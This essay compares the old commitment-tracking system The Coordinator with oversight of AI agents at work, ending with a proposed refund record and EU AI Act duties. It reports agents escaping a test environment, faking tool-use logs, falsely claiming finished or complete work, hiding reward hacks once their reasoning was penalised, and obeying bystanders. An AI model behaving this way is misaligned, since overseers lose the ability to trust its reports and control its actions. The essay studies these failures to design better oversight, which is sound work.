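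AGNTCY sketches how an agent might get a person's approval for an action. An engineer asks an agent to find out why an online checkout is slow, and that agent brings in a specialist agent, which asks to restart the payment service. Both agents' tasks pause while the request is passed up to the engineer. If she approves, the specialist gets a short-lived credential containing her identity, the chain of agents, the task's number and permission only to restart the payment service. AGNTCY does not issue such credentials yet, and A2A does not specify what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

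The specialist can consider the engineer's original aim when she decides, but it would not restrict her. The aim is written in ordinary prose, so no program further down the chain can check an action against it.

AGNTCY supports its case for narrow credentials with a recent OpenAI security test. Agents that had to solve a benchmark found an unknown software flaw, escaped their test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is weaker evidence than AGNTCY suggests, because the agents got out by exploiting a flaw, and an agent that can do that may not need permission. Narrow credentials would have limited only what the agents could do by legitimate means.

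### Contracts between agents

The proposal by Tomašev and colleagues comes closest to Singh's commitments. The delegating agent would first divide the work into pieces small enough to verify. It would then make a contract with whoever takes each piece, stating what evidence will show that the piece is complete and how often to report progress. The contract would bind both sides. It could provide compensation if the delegating agent cancels, and allow either side to renegotiate after an outside event.

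An agent that delegates work would hand over only the permissions needed for that work. Suppose A gives a job to B, and B gives part of it to C. B checks C's work and sends A a signed statement about it with its own result. A relies on B's check and doesn't have to monitor C. If C's work causes a loss, A holds B liable, and B can try to recover the loss from C. B therefore can't escape a commitment by delegating it, which settles the question that Singh's notation left open.

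Before starting work, agent B would put down a deposit. Once agent A accepted the work, it would issue B a signed receipt. A could challenge the result within a fixed period by putting down a matching deposit. If software could not settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents would, whereas the Coordinator had no such outside judge.

Tomašev and colleagues propose this framework but have not tested it in use. They acknowledge that negotiating and verifying may take more effort than a small job is worth, and suggest skipping the process for short, predictable tasks. They also warn that agents could build a good record by accepting only easy work.

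Dividing a task into smaller parts makes only some of the work easier to check. An agent can check that Ruth's report covers all four quarters and that the totals match the accounts. It is much harder to check whether the report explains the fall in sales well enough for Thursday's meeting, and checking each part separately would not answer that question. The framework refers such work to the panel, which would probably decide after the meeting.

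The person who starts a long chain of delegated work can't reasonably audit every agent in it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks" at set points, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. But agents generally don't own anything, so the value of an agent's acceptance of liability depends on the company or person backing it, and the contract would have to name that backer.

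## Which of the objections hold when an AI agent is tracked

Most complaints about The Coordinator concerned what it required of people like Paul. He had to learn the menu, choose a label for each message and live with a record that others could use against him. If an AI agent takes over his side of the conversation, it can fill in every field almost instantly. This removes the extra work that, according to Grudin's argument about unequal burdens, contributed most to the failure of group software. But the agent's labels may still be wrong, so somebody has to check them.

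### The work of checking

Programmers have the most experience of this, because coding agents now send them many pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a reviewer normally has to approve before it becomes part of the project.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8 per cent had more to review, and 57.7 per cent called the increase moderate or significant. Respondents wanted an AI-written change to be limited in scope and to come with a reason, evidence of testing and a person who would look after the code later, but they did not reject a change just because an AI had written it. When these things were missing, reviewers had to supply them, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt". They also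 cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code.

The unequal burden therefore returns, but between different people, because the person who sets an agent to work saves time while the reviewer spends time checking the result. If Ruth has an agent draft her report and checks it herself, she does the checking but also saves time on the writing. If Paul's agent writes the report and Paul forwards it unread, Ruth has to do the checking that he used to do as he wrote.

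Reviewers may check agents' work less closely as they review more of it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, mostly during the first half of 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of the changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the latest tenth. Their comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Their median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because more work was waiting.

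The agents may have improved, since their makers updated them during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality to rule this out. But median change size stayed flat, and approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. Some of that may be reasonable trust, but an approval looks the same in the record whether the reviewer read every line or none.

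*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from customer service. In a randomised experiment with 647 workers at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024, about half supervised an AI agent that handled standard enquiries, and dealt with the other enquiries themselves. Chats became shorter, and the supervisors gave more uninterrupted attention to the customers they were serving directly. But customers rated the standard chats lower, and workers put less effort into chats that reached them after the customer had become annoyed. Overall, service got faster with no material change in quality.

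The agent was eligible for fewer than a tenth of the chats, so the experiment can't show what happens when an agent handles most of them. But it does show that supervising an agent can take less time than the agent saves. Software flagged the chats that seemed to be going wrong, so the workers didn't have to approve every message.

Checking is harder when an agent produces a lot at once. Of the 14 researchers in *Atlas* (2026), who all used agents in their work, ten felt overwhelmed by the volume of output and seven said there was too much to review completely. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) dealt with this by giving agents small tasks they could check quickly. That works, but somebody has to divide up the task first. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says more generally that reducing supervision moves the work of verification to other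 stages, such as deciding beforehand what an agent may do and repairing mistakes afterwards.

### When software decides what counts as a promise

The Coordinator made people choose labels for their messages because its designers did not want a program to interpret the text. Language models can now read ordinary text and label it. Ruth and Paul could discuss the branch figures however they liked, and a model could record afterwards that Ruth had asked for the figures and Paul had agreed to ring the branches.

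This would answer much of the conversation analysts' objection. Ruth would no longer have to decide, before hearing Paul's reply, whether her opening question was a request, because the model could classify it after the exchange ended.

*Smart To-Do* (2020) describes an early system that looked for sentences in work e-mail where the sender promised to do something. It found 84 per cent of them, and 86 per cent of the sentences it flagged were real commitments. If an office made 1,000 promises by e-mail, the system would miss 160 and record about 137 that nobody had made.

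Language models have improved on the older techniques, but the recent tests are small. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) compared a model's labels with one person's on 85 sentences. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.88 for five broad classes such as directives and commissives, but only 0.53 for 51 finer ones. The person had used the model's instructions as a guide, which may have raised both figures. A model that can tell a promise from a request may still confuse a promise to do something with a promise to decide by Thursday whether to do it, which The Coordinator treated as different moves.

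Hints are even harder. In *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025), most models did much worse when a sentence's form did not match its purpose. Those models are now old, and the best of them handled indirect speech well. But people also did worst on indirect requests, which suggests that some of these sentences have no clear answer, even for a better model.

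The result also depends on what the people who set up the model mean by a promise. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) built a detector for promises of later action and compared its labels with those in a set of everyday dialogues where other researchers had already marked the commissives. Agreement was low (kappa = 0.10), mainly because the researchers' label also covered accepting an offer or doing something within the conversation. Suchman's question about who defines the categories therefore still applies, even though the menu is gone. The definitions are now in the model's instructions, which the people it labels may never see.

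With The Coordinator, Paul chose the labels for his own messages, so a wrong label was at least his own mistake. If a model does the labelling and records his "I'll see what I can do" as a promise, he can correct it only by checking the record, which takes up the effort he saved on labelling. Similarly, if the model records Ruth's hint "It would be good to see the branch figures" as a request, Paul can no longer politely ignore it, and she can no longer say that she was only thinking aloud.

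When the recipient is an agent, a misreading can do damage before anybody looks at the record. An agent that takes Ruth's remark as an instruction may e-mail every branch manager within a minute.

Agents can label their messages to each other explicitly without losing anything, because they don't need to hint and can choose from a long menu of labels as easily as a short one. Rigid categories cause social problems only when a person is at one end of the conversation.

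Suchman's other complaint about fit was that an orderly file leaves out how people did the work. The accounts clerk's file didn't show how she worked out that a page was missing, but an agent's log can include every document it opened and every search it ran. However, a company that hires someone else's agent may not get to see that log, and Ruth can use a log of several thousand steps only if someone has time to read it or software can find the relevant part.

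### Control moves to the people around the agent

Suchman objected that The Coordinator disciplined the people whose work it recorded. This objection has little force on an AI agent's own behalf, because nobody has shown that keeping a log harms an agent, and an agent has no career for the log to damage.

But a record of what agents do also records the people who instruct and check them. To reduce careless approvals, Yu and colleagues suggest that teams audit reviewers who approve many agent changes in a row, and show reviewers how their own approval rates have changed. This is sensible if reviewers are approving changes carelessly, but it is also performance monitoring with feedback, the kind of monitoring more strongly associated with stress in studies of monitored employees. At Alibaba, the researchers could study how supervisors divided their attention because the company logged the supervisors'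 clicks and typing.

Suchman also thought The Coordinator would reinforce existing authority. A different problem with agents is that they may obey people who have no authority over a given promise. In The Coordinator, only the requester could declare a request fulfilled. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested how language models handle a similar rule in a simulated workplace chat. Smaller models kept acting on a promise even after the person they owed it to had released them from it. Larger models, and those that reasoned before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models resumed a promise on a bystander's word.

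So if Paul's agent has promised Ruth a report, a colleague who wants the agent to do something else might be able to cancel that promise with one message. Paul might give in to the same pressure, especially from a manager, but he would probably think to warn Ruth. The workplace was artificial and the other participants followed scripts, so we don't know how often this happens in real offices.

### False reports that the work is done

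People sometimes say they have finished when they haven't, so The Coordinator left it to the requester to declare the work complete. Recent measurements suggest that this precaution matters at least as much with agents.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of what the agents had done. They found that 162 reports (37.24 per cent) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

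In one case, an agent had to update a pull request. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the pull request was unchanged. The merge, the tests and the upload were all real, so someone who checked only those would have accepted the report.

Yang and colleagues also followed what happened after users challenged such claims and the agents admitted the error. Sorting out each case took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.57 minutes). Neither time includes users' reading and thinking between messages.

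Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ran a more controlled test. They asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of files, for example in a security audit, and report how much they had covered. An agent got credit for a file if it had seen even one line found only in that file. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent still missed at least one file. The table shows what the agents reported in those incomplete runs.

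| What the agent reported | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|
| It had reviewed everything | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 27.5% |
| It had not covered every file | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had seen at least part of every file.

These figures are not a general rate of false reporting. The collections were large and tangled, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and several of the models already have successors. There was also no human comparison, so we can't tell whether tired employees with the same files would have been more honest.

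An agent's report is easier to check than Paul's account of his week, because software can compare it with the agent's log. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares each claim with the log. It caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model caught only 60 per cent when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. An automatic check could therefore take over much of the reviewers' work, though this one missed about one unfaithful claim in eight.

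The check is reliable only if the log is accurate. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR found clear signs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that agents had faked records of their own tool use. The safest evidence of what an agent did comes from a system the agent can't write to, such as the payment service's own list of payments.

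### What happened when Google penalised the reasoning

Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a result that shows how easily they can spoil this evidence.

Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. In one small training run, which was not part of any model Google released, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

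Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, the model's reasoning used terms related to hacking 61 per cent less often, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away.

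If the hacks increased in line with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grading, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although there were only two runs. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

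The AI agent closely resembles monitored workers in one respect. Like Grudin's employees who stopped reporting "priority problems", it was penalized for mentioning the problem, so it mentioned the problem less often, but the problem remained.

The causes are different, however. The employees decided not to report because they knew it would harm them. Training makes penalised text less likely, so a model can end up leaving it out without fearing punishment or planning to conceal anything. At Zeta, managers got franker notes by limiting who could read the log. A developer can't reassure a model in that way, and has to change what the training rewards and penalises.

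Paul would also start writing more cautiously as soon as he learned that his manager was reading his messages. Logging a finished model doesn't change it, though it may behave differently if the situation looks like a test. The larger risk is that the company later uses the logs to score the model in further training. A company that is careful about training on the logs can therefore keep detailed records of its agents with less risk to their honesty than if it did the same with its staff. It can also run the same agent hundreds of times with and without a particular check and compare the results, which it can't do with an employee.

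### Whether an agent can promise

The designers of The Coordinator thought a promise was a personal undertaking by someone who could have refused. Philosophers disagree about whether language models can do this. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites some who argue that models can't perform speech acts and others who think they may be able to make assertions but no other speech acts.

An agent loses nothing when it breaks its word, whereas a person who lets a colleague down may lose trust, money or a job. This seems a better reason not to rely on an agent's promise than to deny that it made one. It would be unwise to lend much to a bankrupt man, but he can still promise to repay a loan, and we would say he had broken his promise if he didn't.

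A more practical requirement comes from Searle, who held that a promise presupposes that the speaker can do what he promises. An agent that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" often can't, because it does not run again until the user writes to it. Tang and colleagues, who call this an empty commitment, gave models 293 requests for things like reminders and callbacks. When the models had no tools and no information about their own limits, four small open models made an empty promise or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9 per cent of replies. A leading model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4 per cent, although it also judged the replies.

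Tang and colleagues told the small models plainly what they could not do. This cut failures by nearly half in setups where the models could not fulfil any of the requests, but it made no difference when they had a scheduling tool, because they still promised reminders without using the tool to set them. Stricter instructions removed most failures, but the models then refused more requests they could have met. If an agent says yes to everything, Ruth learns no more from its yes than from Paul's when he is afraid to say no.

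Suppose Ruth buys a report from an outside firm, and the firm's AI agent writes, "You'll have it by Thursday." The report doesn't arrive by then. We can understand what the agent did in at least three ways.

The firm may have made the promise through the agent. Ruth then has somebody who can pay compensation or put things right. But perhaps no one at the firm saw the message, and the firm may reply that its agent had no authority to set dates. An agent also can't bind just anyone. If it tells a customer that "a colleague will call you back" but can't pass on the request, no colleague has promised anything.

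In Singh's view, the message itself created a public commitment, so Ruth doesn't need to settle whether a language model has intentions. But this establishes only that the commitment exists, not who will fulfill it.

The agent may also have made only a prediction, like the airline worker who told the pilot that the other plane should be leaving soon. If 19 out of 20 such statements from this agent have come true, Ruth can plan around the next one, but she has no complaint against anybody if it turns out wrong. To know that rate, she would need a count of deliveries that did not come from the agent's own reports.

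The first two views are compatible, since the message can determine what is owed and the firm can owe it. Combining them is most useful for work that somebody is paying for or depends on. For small jobs inside a team, a prediction is enough, as long as people know it is only a prediction. None of this depends on whether the agent itself can promise, but the firm has to say in advance which of its agent's statements it will honor.

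The table sets out what becomes of each objection when an agent does the work that The Coordinator tracked.

| Objection to The Coordinator | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The menus are hard to learn | Lapses | An agent can use them without training sessions or practice |
| Labelling takes effort | Shifts onto people | Agents label at almost no cost, but people have to check and correct the labels |
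| Speakers have to choose a label too early | Mostly lapses | A model can label the exchange once it is over |
| Labels leave no room for tact | Lapses between agents; persists for people | A model may record a person's hint as a request |
| Somebody else defines the categories | Persists | The definitions move from the menu to the model's instructions |
| The file leaves out how the work got done | Persists in part | An agent's log can show each step, if people can see it and have time to read it |
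| The record puts workers under surveillance | Shifts onto people | Logs of agents also show who instructed, approved and corrected them |
| People tailor the record to the measure | Persists, with a different cause | Training can remove the mention of a fault and leave the fault |
| A promise means little from someone who can't refuse | Persists | Some agents agree to things they have no means of doing |

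## Designing one record that people and AI agents both work under

When a company's AI agent misleads a customer, somebody at the company has to answer for it. After Air Canada's chatbot gave misleading advice, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, according to CMSWire. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable, as the Hitachi Research Institute recounts. The ruling doesn't settle the law in other countries, but it seems fair, since the airline chose to use the chatbot and could have corrected it.

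It is harder to say who inside the company should be held accountable. A manager who checks the records will often find one person's name close to the mistake, possibly that of a junior employee who approved what the agent proposed.

### The nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people tend to take the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, while the system's reputation stays intact. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

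One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on "Human Error" in a front-page headline. The operators had made the accident worse, but they had acted on false information. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that workers were trying to unclog when the accident began.

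Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up while the other pushed it down, and neither could tell from the controls what the other was doing. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only later that Airbus had known about the sensor problem and begun to replace the sensors. The autopilot had met its certification standard, which required it to give the pilots a set time to take over.

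Elish doesn't think this happens in every accident. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By then investigators had spent months on the case, and the technicians had no way to see that the machine was malfunctioning. Elish also writes about public perceptions of blame, chiefly in America, not about legal liability. We can't tell from a few famous accidents how often employers blame the wrong person.

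Still, a clerk who approves an agent's proposed payment after reading a two-line summary is in a position much like the operators'. An ordinary log would put her name beside the payment and omit what the summary left out. A fairer record would also include a copy of what her screen showed and whether she had the power to stop the payment. No study has tested whether this would change whom managers blame, but the clerk could at least cite it in her defense.

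### Agents that leave the problem to each other

A company might try to spare the clerk by having agents check each other's work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether this works. They gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all of them agents, and ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. All the agents in a team used the same model, one of five Claude models from Anthropic.

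In one job, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one away cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget allowed it to treat only 14. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

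Teams chose cost more often than single agents did. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 and 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second job, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. So a company can't predict how a team of agents will behave in one job from the model's general ability or from its behaviour in another job.

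The table shows the estimated improvement over the ordinary team, in percentage points, averaged across the models. The improvement is in the share of sepsis cases caught, or in the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 4.3 |
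| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (could be chance) |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, who was responsible for making the finished program meet its safety goal and could change anyone's work. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the job. Only combining the safety lead with the manager's specification helped reliably, and even then one model's recommender stayed 8 points behind its single agent.

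Reviews did not reliably close the gap, whether the agents reviewed each other, had separate reviewers or submitted their work to the manager. This was true even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, or that they should report concerns to the manager, didn't reliably help either.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Using a model to read the transcripts, they found that agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to try to fix it when they saw it missing patients. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a fix, the single agent's advantage on sepsis fell from 24 points to 4. On the recommender it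 fell only from 12 to 10, so something else must explain most of that gap.

These teams contained no people, and other companies' models may behave differently. But the failures of mutual review suggest that a second agent may not catch what the first one missed.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act also has rules on logs and oversight for high-risk systems, which include those used for hiring and biometric identification. These systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime so that people can identify risks and monitor how they operate, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Companies that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

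The system has to let those people understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Among high-risk systems, Article 12 requires only those that identify people remotely, by their faces or other features, to log who verified a match.

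None of these duties binds companies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and staff evaluation, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. One standard, on quality management, came out that month, and the others were still in preparation.

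The rules give overseers authority but do not specify how much time they should have for each case. A company could give a trained clerk full authority to reject refunds but send her one every twenty seconds. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea". IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns companies not to use an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what they may decide, what should make them step in and whom they can turn to.

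### A refund that goes wrong

No study has tested a record designed for a team of people and agents. The whole design below is inferred from findings about related systems.

Suppose an online shop handles 400 refund requests a day. Nadia and Colin are the clerks, and Helen supervises them. An intake agent reads each customer's message, an assessment agent compares the claim with the order and proposes an amount, and a payment agent sends the money. The agents need a clerk's approval to refund more than £100.

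Helen answers for the rules and the spending limits, and she can change them or switch the agents off. Without those powers, she would replace someone below her as the crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she couldn't prevent. Following the result with agent teams, she writes half a page defining a correct refund: the right customer receives the amount owed, once. She makes the assessment agent the lead for the whole process. The lead in the experiment could alter anyone's work, but this one can only hold a payment, because a wrong hold causes a delay while a wrong alteration can lose money. Nobody knows whether a lead with less power would help as much.

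On Monday Mrs Lund writes that one of her two £60 lamps arrived smashed and asks for a refund for it. The intake agent copies the order total, £120, into the record and tells her she will have the refund by Thursday. The assessment agent finds that she has attached a photograph, as the rule for damaged goods requires, and proposes paying £120. Colin sees the amount, the word "damaged" and a note that the photograph is in order, and approves the payment. On Tuesday the payment agent sends the money and reports that the refund is complete. But Mrs Lund has closed the card she paid with, and on Wednesday the payment company sends the money back.

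A simple log would show a completed refund of £120, approved by Colin. Mrs Lund might look dishonest when she complained, and Colin would look careless once somebody noticed the amount. The table shows a fuller record as of Wednesday afternoon.

| Field | Entry | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Mrs Lund's message in her own words | The label "damaged" loses the fact that only one lamp broke |
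| Who answers | Helen, refunds supervisor | An agent can't put things right with its own money |
| Who took it on | Payment agent; accepted on Monday | Assigning work to someone doesn't show that they agreed to do it |
| Promise to the customer | Refund by Thursday; made by the intake agent | The shop may have to honour it |
| Amount and rule | £120; damaged goods rule, version of 2 November | Anyone can check whether the rule exists and supports the amount |
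| Approval | Colin; a copy of the screen he saw; power to refuse | He can show that the message was not on the screen |
| Completion reported | Payment agent, Tuesday | This is only a claim |
| Outside evidence | Payment company: money returned, card closed | The agent can't edit this source |
| Completion accepted | Not yet | The refund has to stay on somebody's list |
| Exceptions and disputes | Colin: "I wasn't shown the customer's message" | His objection stays beside the entry it concerns |

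The returned payment reopens the case and puts it on Nadia's list a day before the promised date. She reads the message, corrects the amount to £60 and leaves the old figure visible. She then asks Mrs Lund for her bank details. If the details don't arrive until Friday, Nadia agrees a new date with her, and the record keeps both dates. Helen changes the approval screen to show the customer's message and tells the agents to add up the items claimed instead of copying the order total.

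The field for the rule guards against made-up rules. When customers of the software company Cursor asked why they kept getting logged out, a support AI called Sam blamed a new login policy that did not exist, Fortune reported. If an agent has to link each decision to a rule on file, software can reject any link that doesn't match one. This check would not have caught the mistake with the lamps, because that rule was real and the agent misapplied it.

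### Who may write what

Helen and the clerks choose the list of reasons for a refund, such as "damaged", "late" or "wrong item", because Winograd and Suchman agreed that people who do the work know things about it that designers miss. The agents may suggest a new reason but can't add one. If many refunds are filed under "other", the list probably needs changing. Each version stays on file with its dates, so an auditor can tell which list and rules applied to Mrs Lund's lamp. This takes some effort, and if a shop revised its list every week, its monthly figures would soon be hard to compare.

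Colin can refuse to approve a refund because he doesn't have enough information or time. He needs this option because commitments worked best where people felt safe saying no, as The Coordinator's designers observed. An agent has to decline in the same way when it lacks the means to do something. The refund then passes to a clerk, who tells the customer about the delay and can do something about it.

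Colin can also dispute an entry, but nobody can delete the original. Helen hears most disputes, but the finance manager hears those about Helen's own rules, since she shouldn't decide them herself. Employees who fear their supervisor may still keep quiet, and the form can't prevent that.

Customers seldom write to confirm that a refund has arrived, so the shop can't follow The Coordinator in relying on the requester to close the matter. Instead, the matter closes when the payment company confirms that the money went through, and Mrs Lund has 30 days to reopen it. If she says nothing, the record should be marked "no objection" rather than "accepted", because she may not have checked her bank statement.

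Staff also need a way to break the rules openly. Suppose a customer phones in tears because a wedding present arrived broken, and Nadia promises her a replacement that same day, before any record exists. Nadia should be able to enter the promise afterwards in her own words, marked as late. The printers who had to use PF2 could not do this honestly, so their records became misleading. If late entries became routine, Helen would do better to change the procedure than to remind everyone to follow it.

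The agents' full logs, including every document they opened and every tool they used, belong in a separate store that engineers can search after a fault. The shop can keep these logs for six months, the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems, though its refund agents probably aren't high-risk. The shared record shows only what the clerks approved, changed, declined and disputed. It leaves out how long they looked at a screen, how many cases they handled in an hour and what they said to each other. Monitoring has shown almost no average effect on performance, so there is little reason to expect that timing the clerks would make refunds more accurate.

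Clerks can read every entry about themselves. Helen can open any refund but has no screen that ranks the clerks. Finance staff see the payments and the outside evidence. After the 30 days, the system hides the approver's name unless the refund is in dispute. Similar limits probably helped Zeta's support staff write frankly about what they didn't know.

### How much the clerks can check

Checking all 400 refunds at three minutes each would take 20 hours. Two clerks working seven and a half hours each have 15 hours between them, even if they answer no customers. Checking a random 5 per cent, or 20 refunds, would take one hour.

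Suppose 2 per cent of refunds are wrong, which is eight a day, and a clerk spots every error in the refunds she checks. The last row of the table assumes that software flags 40 suspicious refunds, such as those where the amount doesn't match the items claimed, and that these include half the errors. The clerks check all 40, plus 20 chosen at random from the rest.

| What the clerks check | Time a day | Errors found, on average | Errors missed, on average |
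|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 refunds | 20 hours | 8 | 0 |
| A random 20 | 1 hour | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| 40 flagged and a random 20 | 3 hours | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The random check turns up no errors on about two days in three. After a week of clean checks, a supervisor could conclude that the agents had made no mistakes, when they had made about 40. The check is more useful for estimating the error rate. Over 20 working days the clerks would examine 400 refunds and find about eight errors, which would suggest a true rate between 1 and 4 per cent.

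Flagging finds about ten times as many errors for three times the work, but only if the flags are good. The random check is still worth an hour because it can find a kind of mistake nobody thought to flag. Real clerks will also miss some errors in the refunds they check, and may check less closely after hundreds of correct ones, as reviewers of AI-written code seem to have done.

Helen could measure this by adding a few refunds with known errors to the queue, counting how many the clerks catch, and stopping the rest before payment. But this would also test the clerks, and in a team of two even an average reveals a good deal about each person. If she does it, she should tell them beforehand and use the result to decide how many cases they can reasonably handle.

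A shop might sensibly decide not to check every refund. If each missed error costs £30 on average and a clerk costs £15 an hour, checking all 400 refunds instead of a random 20 would take 19 more hours, cost £285 more and prevent £228 of errors. Customers lose some of that £228, though, when their refunds are too small. They gain nothing from the hours the shop saves, so the shop should at least make it easy for them to reopen a refund. Software can compare all 400 payments with the payment company's records at almost no cost. It would have caught the returned payment to Mrs Lund, but not the wrong amount unless someone had set it up to count the lamps.

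### The case for logging everything

A safety engineer could object that this record leaves out too much. Nobody knows before an accident which detail will matter, and storage is cheap. Srinivasan and colleagues needed every agent's full transcript to see that agents had noticed missed patients and done nothing. A short record of the same project would have shown eight finished pieces of work. An agent may also put a false statement in a short record, and investigators would then need the full log to expose it.

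This is a convincing argument for keeping complete logs of agents, and the shop keeps them for that reason. It is a weaker argument for logging people. Suppose Colin's screen had shown Mrs Lund's message and he had approved the refund without scrolling down to it. The shared record would not reveal that, though a log of his scrolling would. But Helen would still have to find out whether he was careless or had 90 approvals waiting, and she could learn about the backlog without recording his every movement. Even the AI Act requires logs only of events relevant to certain purposes.

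The shop can't keep the two kinds of log entirely apart, because someone could reconstruct much of Colin's day from the instructions and corrections in the agents' logs. The shop can mask the clerks' names when engineers search the logs, but with only two clerks and a published rota, anyone on the team could guess which clerk an entry refers to.

### The case against sharing the record at all

A union representative might make the opposite objection, that any record shared between staff and agents will end up being used to monitor staff. Helen has promised not to rank the clerks, but her promise won't bind a new manager who wants to know who approves the most faulty refunds, and the data will already be there. Each step will seem reasonable, since the shop does need to know why errors get through. Agre described the same progression from keeping records to using them for other purposes.

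The EU's AI Act offers some protection here. The European Commission's *Employment* page classes an AI system as high-risk if it scores a law firm's associates on their hours and responsiveness and uses the score to share out clients, but not a courier's parcel tracker that reports problems only to the employee in charge. The shop's shared record is like the parcel tracker unless someone uses an AI system to score the clerks from it. The stricter duties would then apply from December 2027, and the company could not avoid them by calling the tool minor, because the Act's exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains. But these rules cover AI systems, so they would not stop a manager from counting Colin's mistakes by hand.

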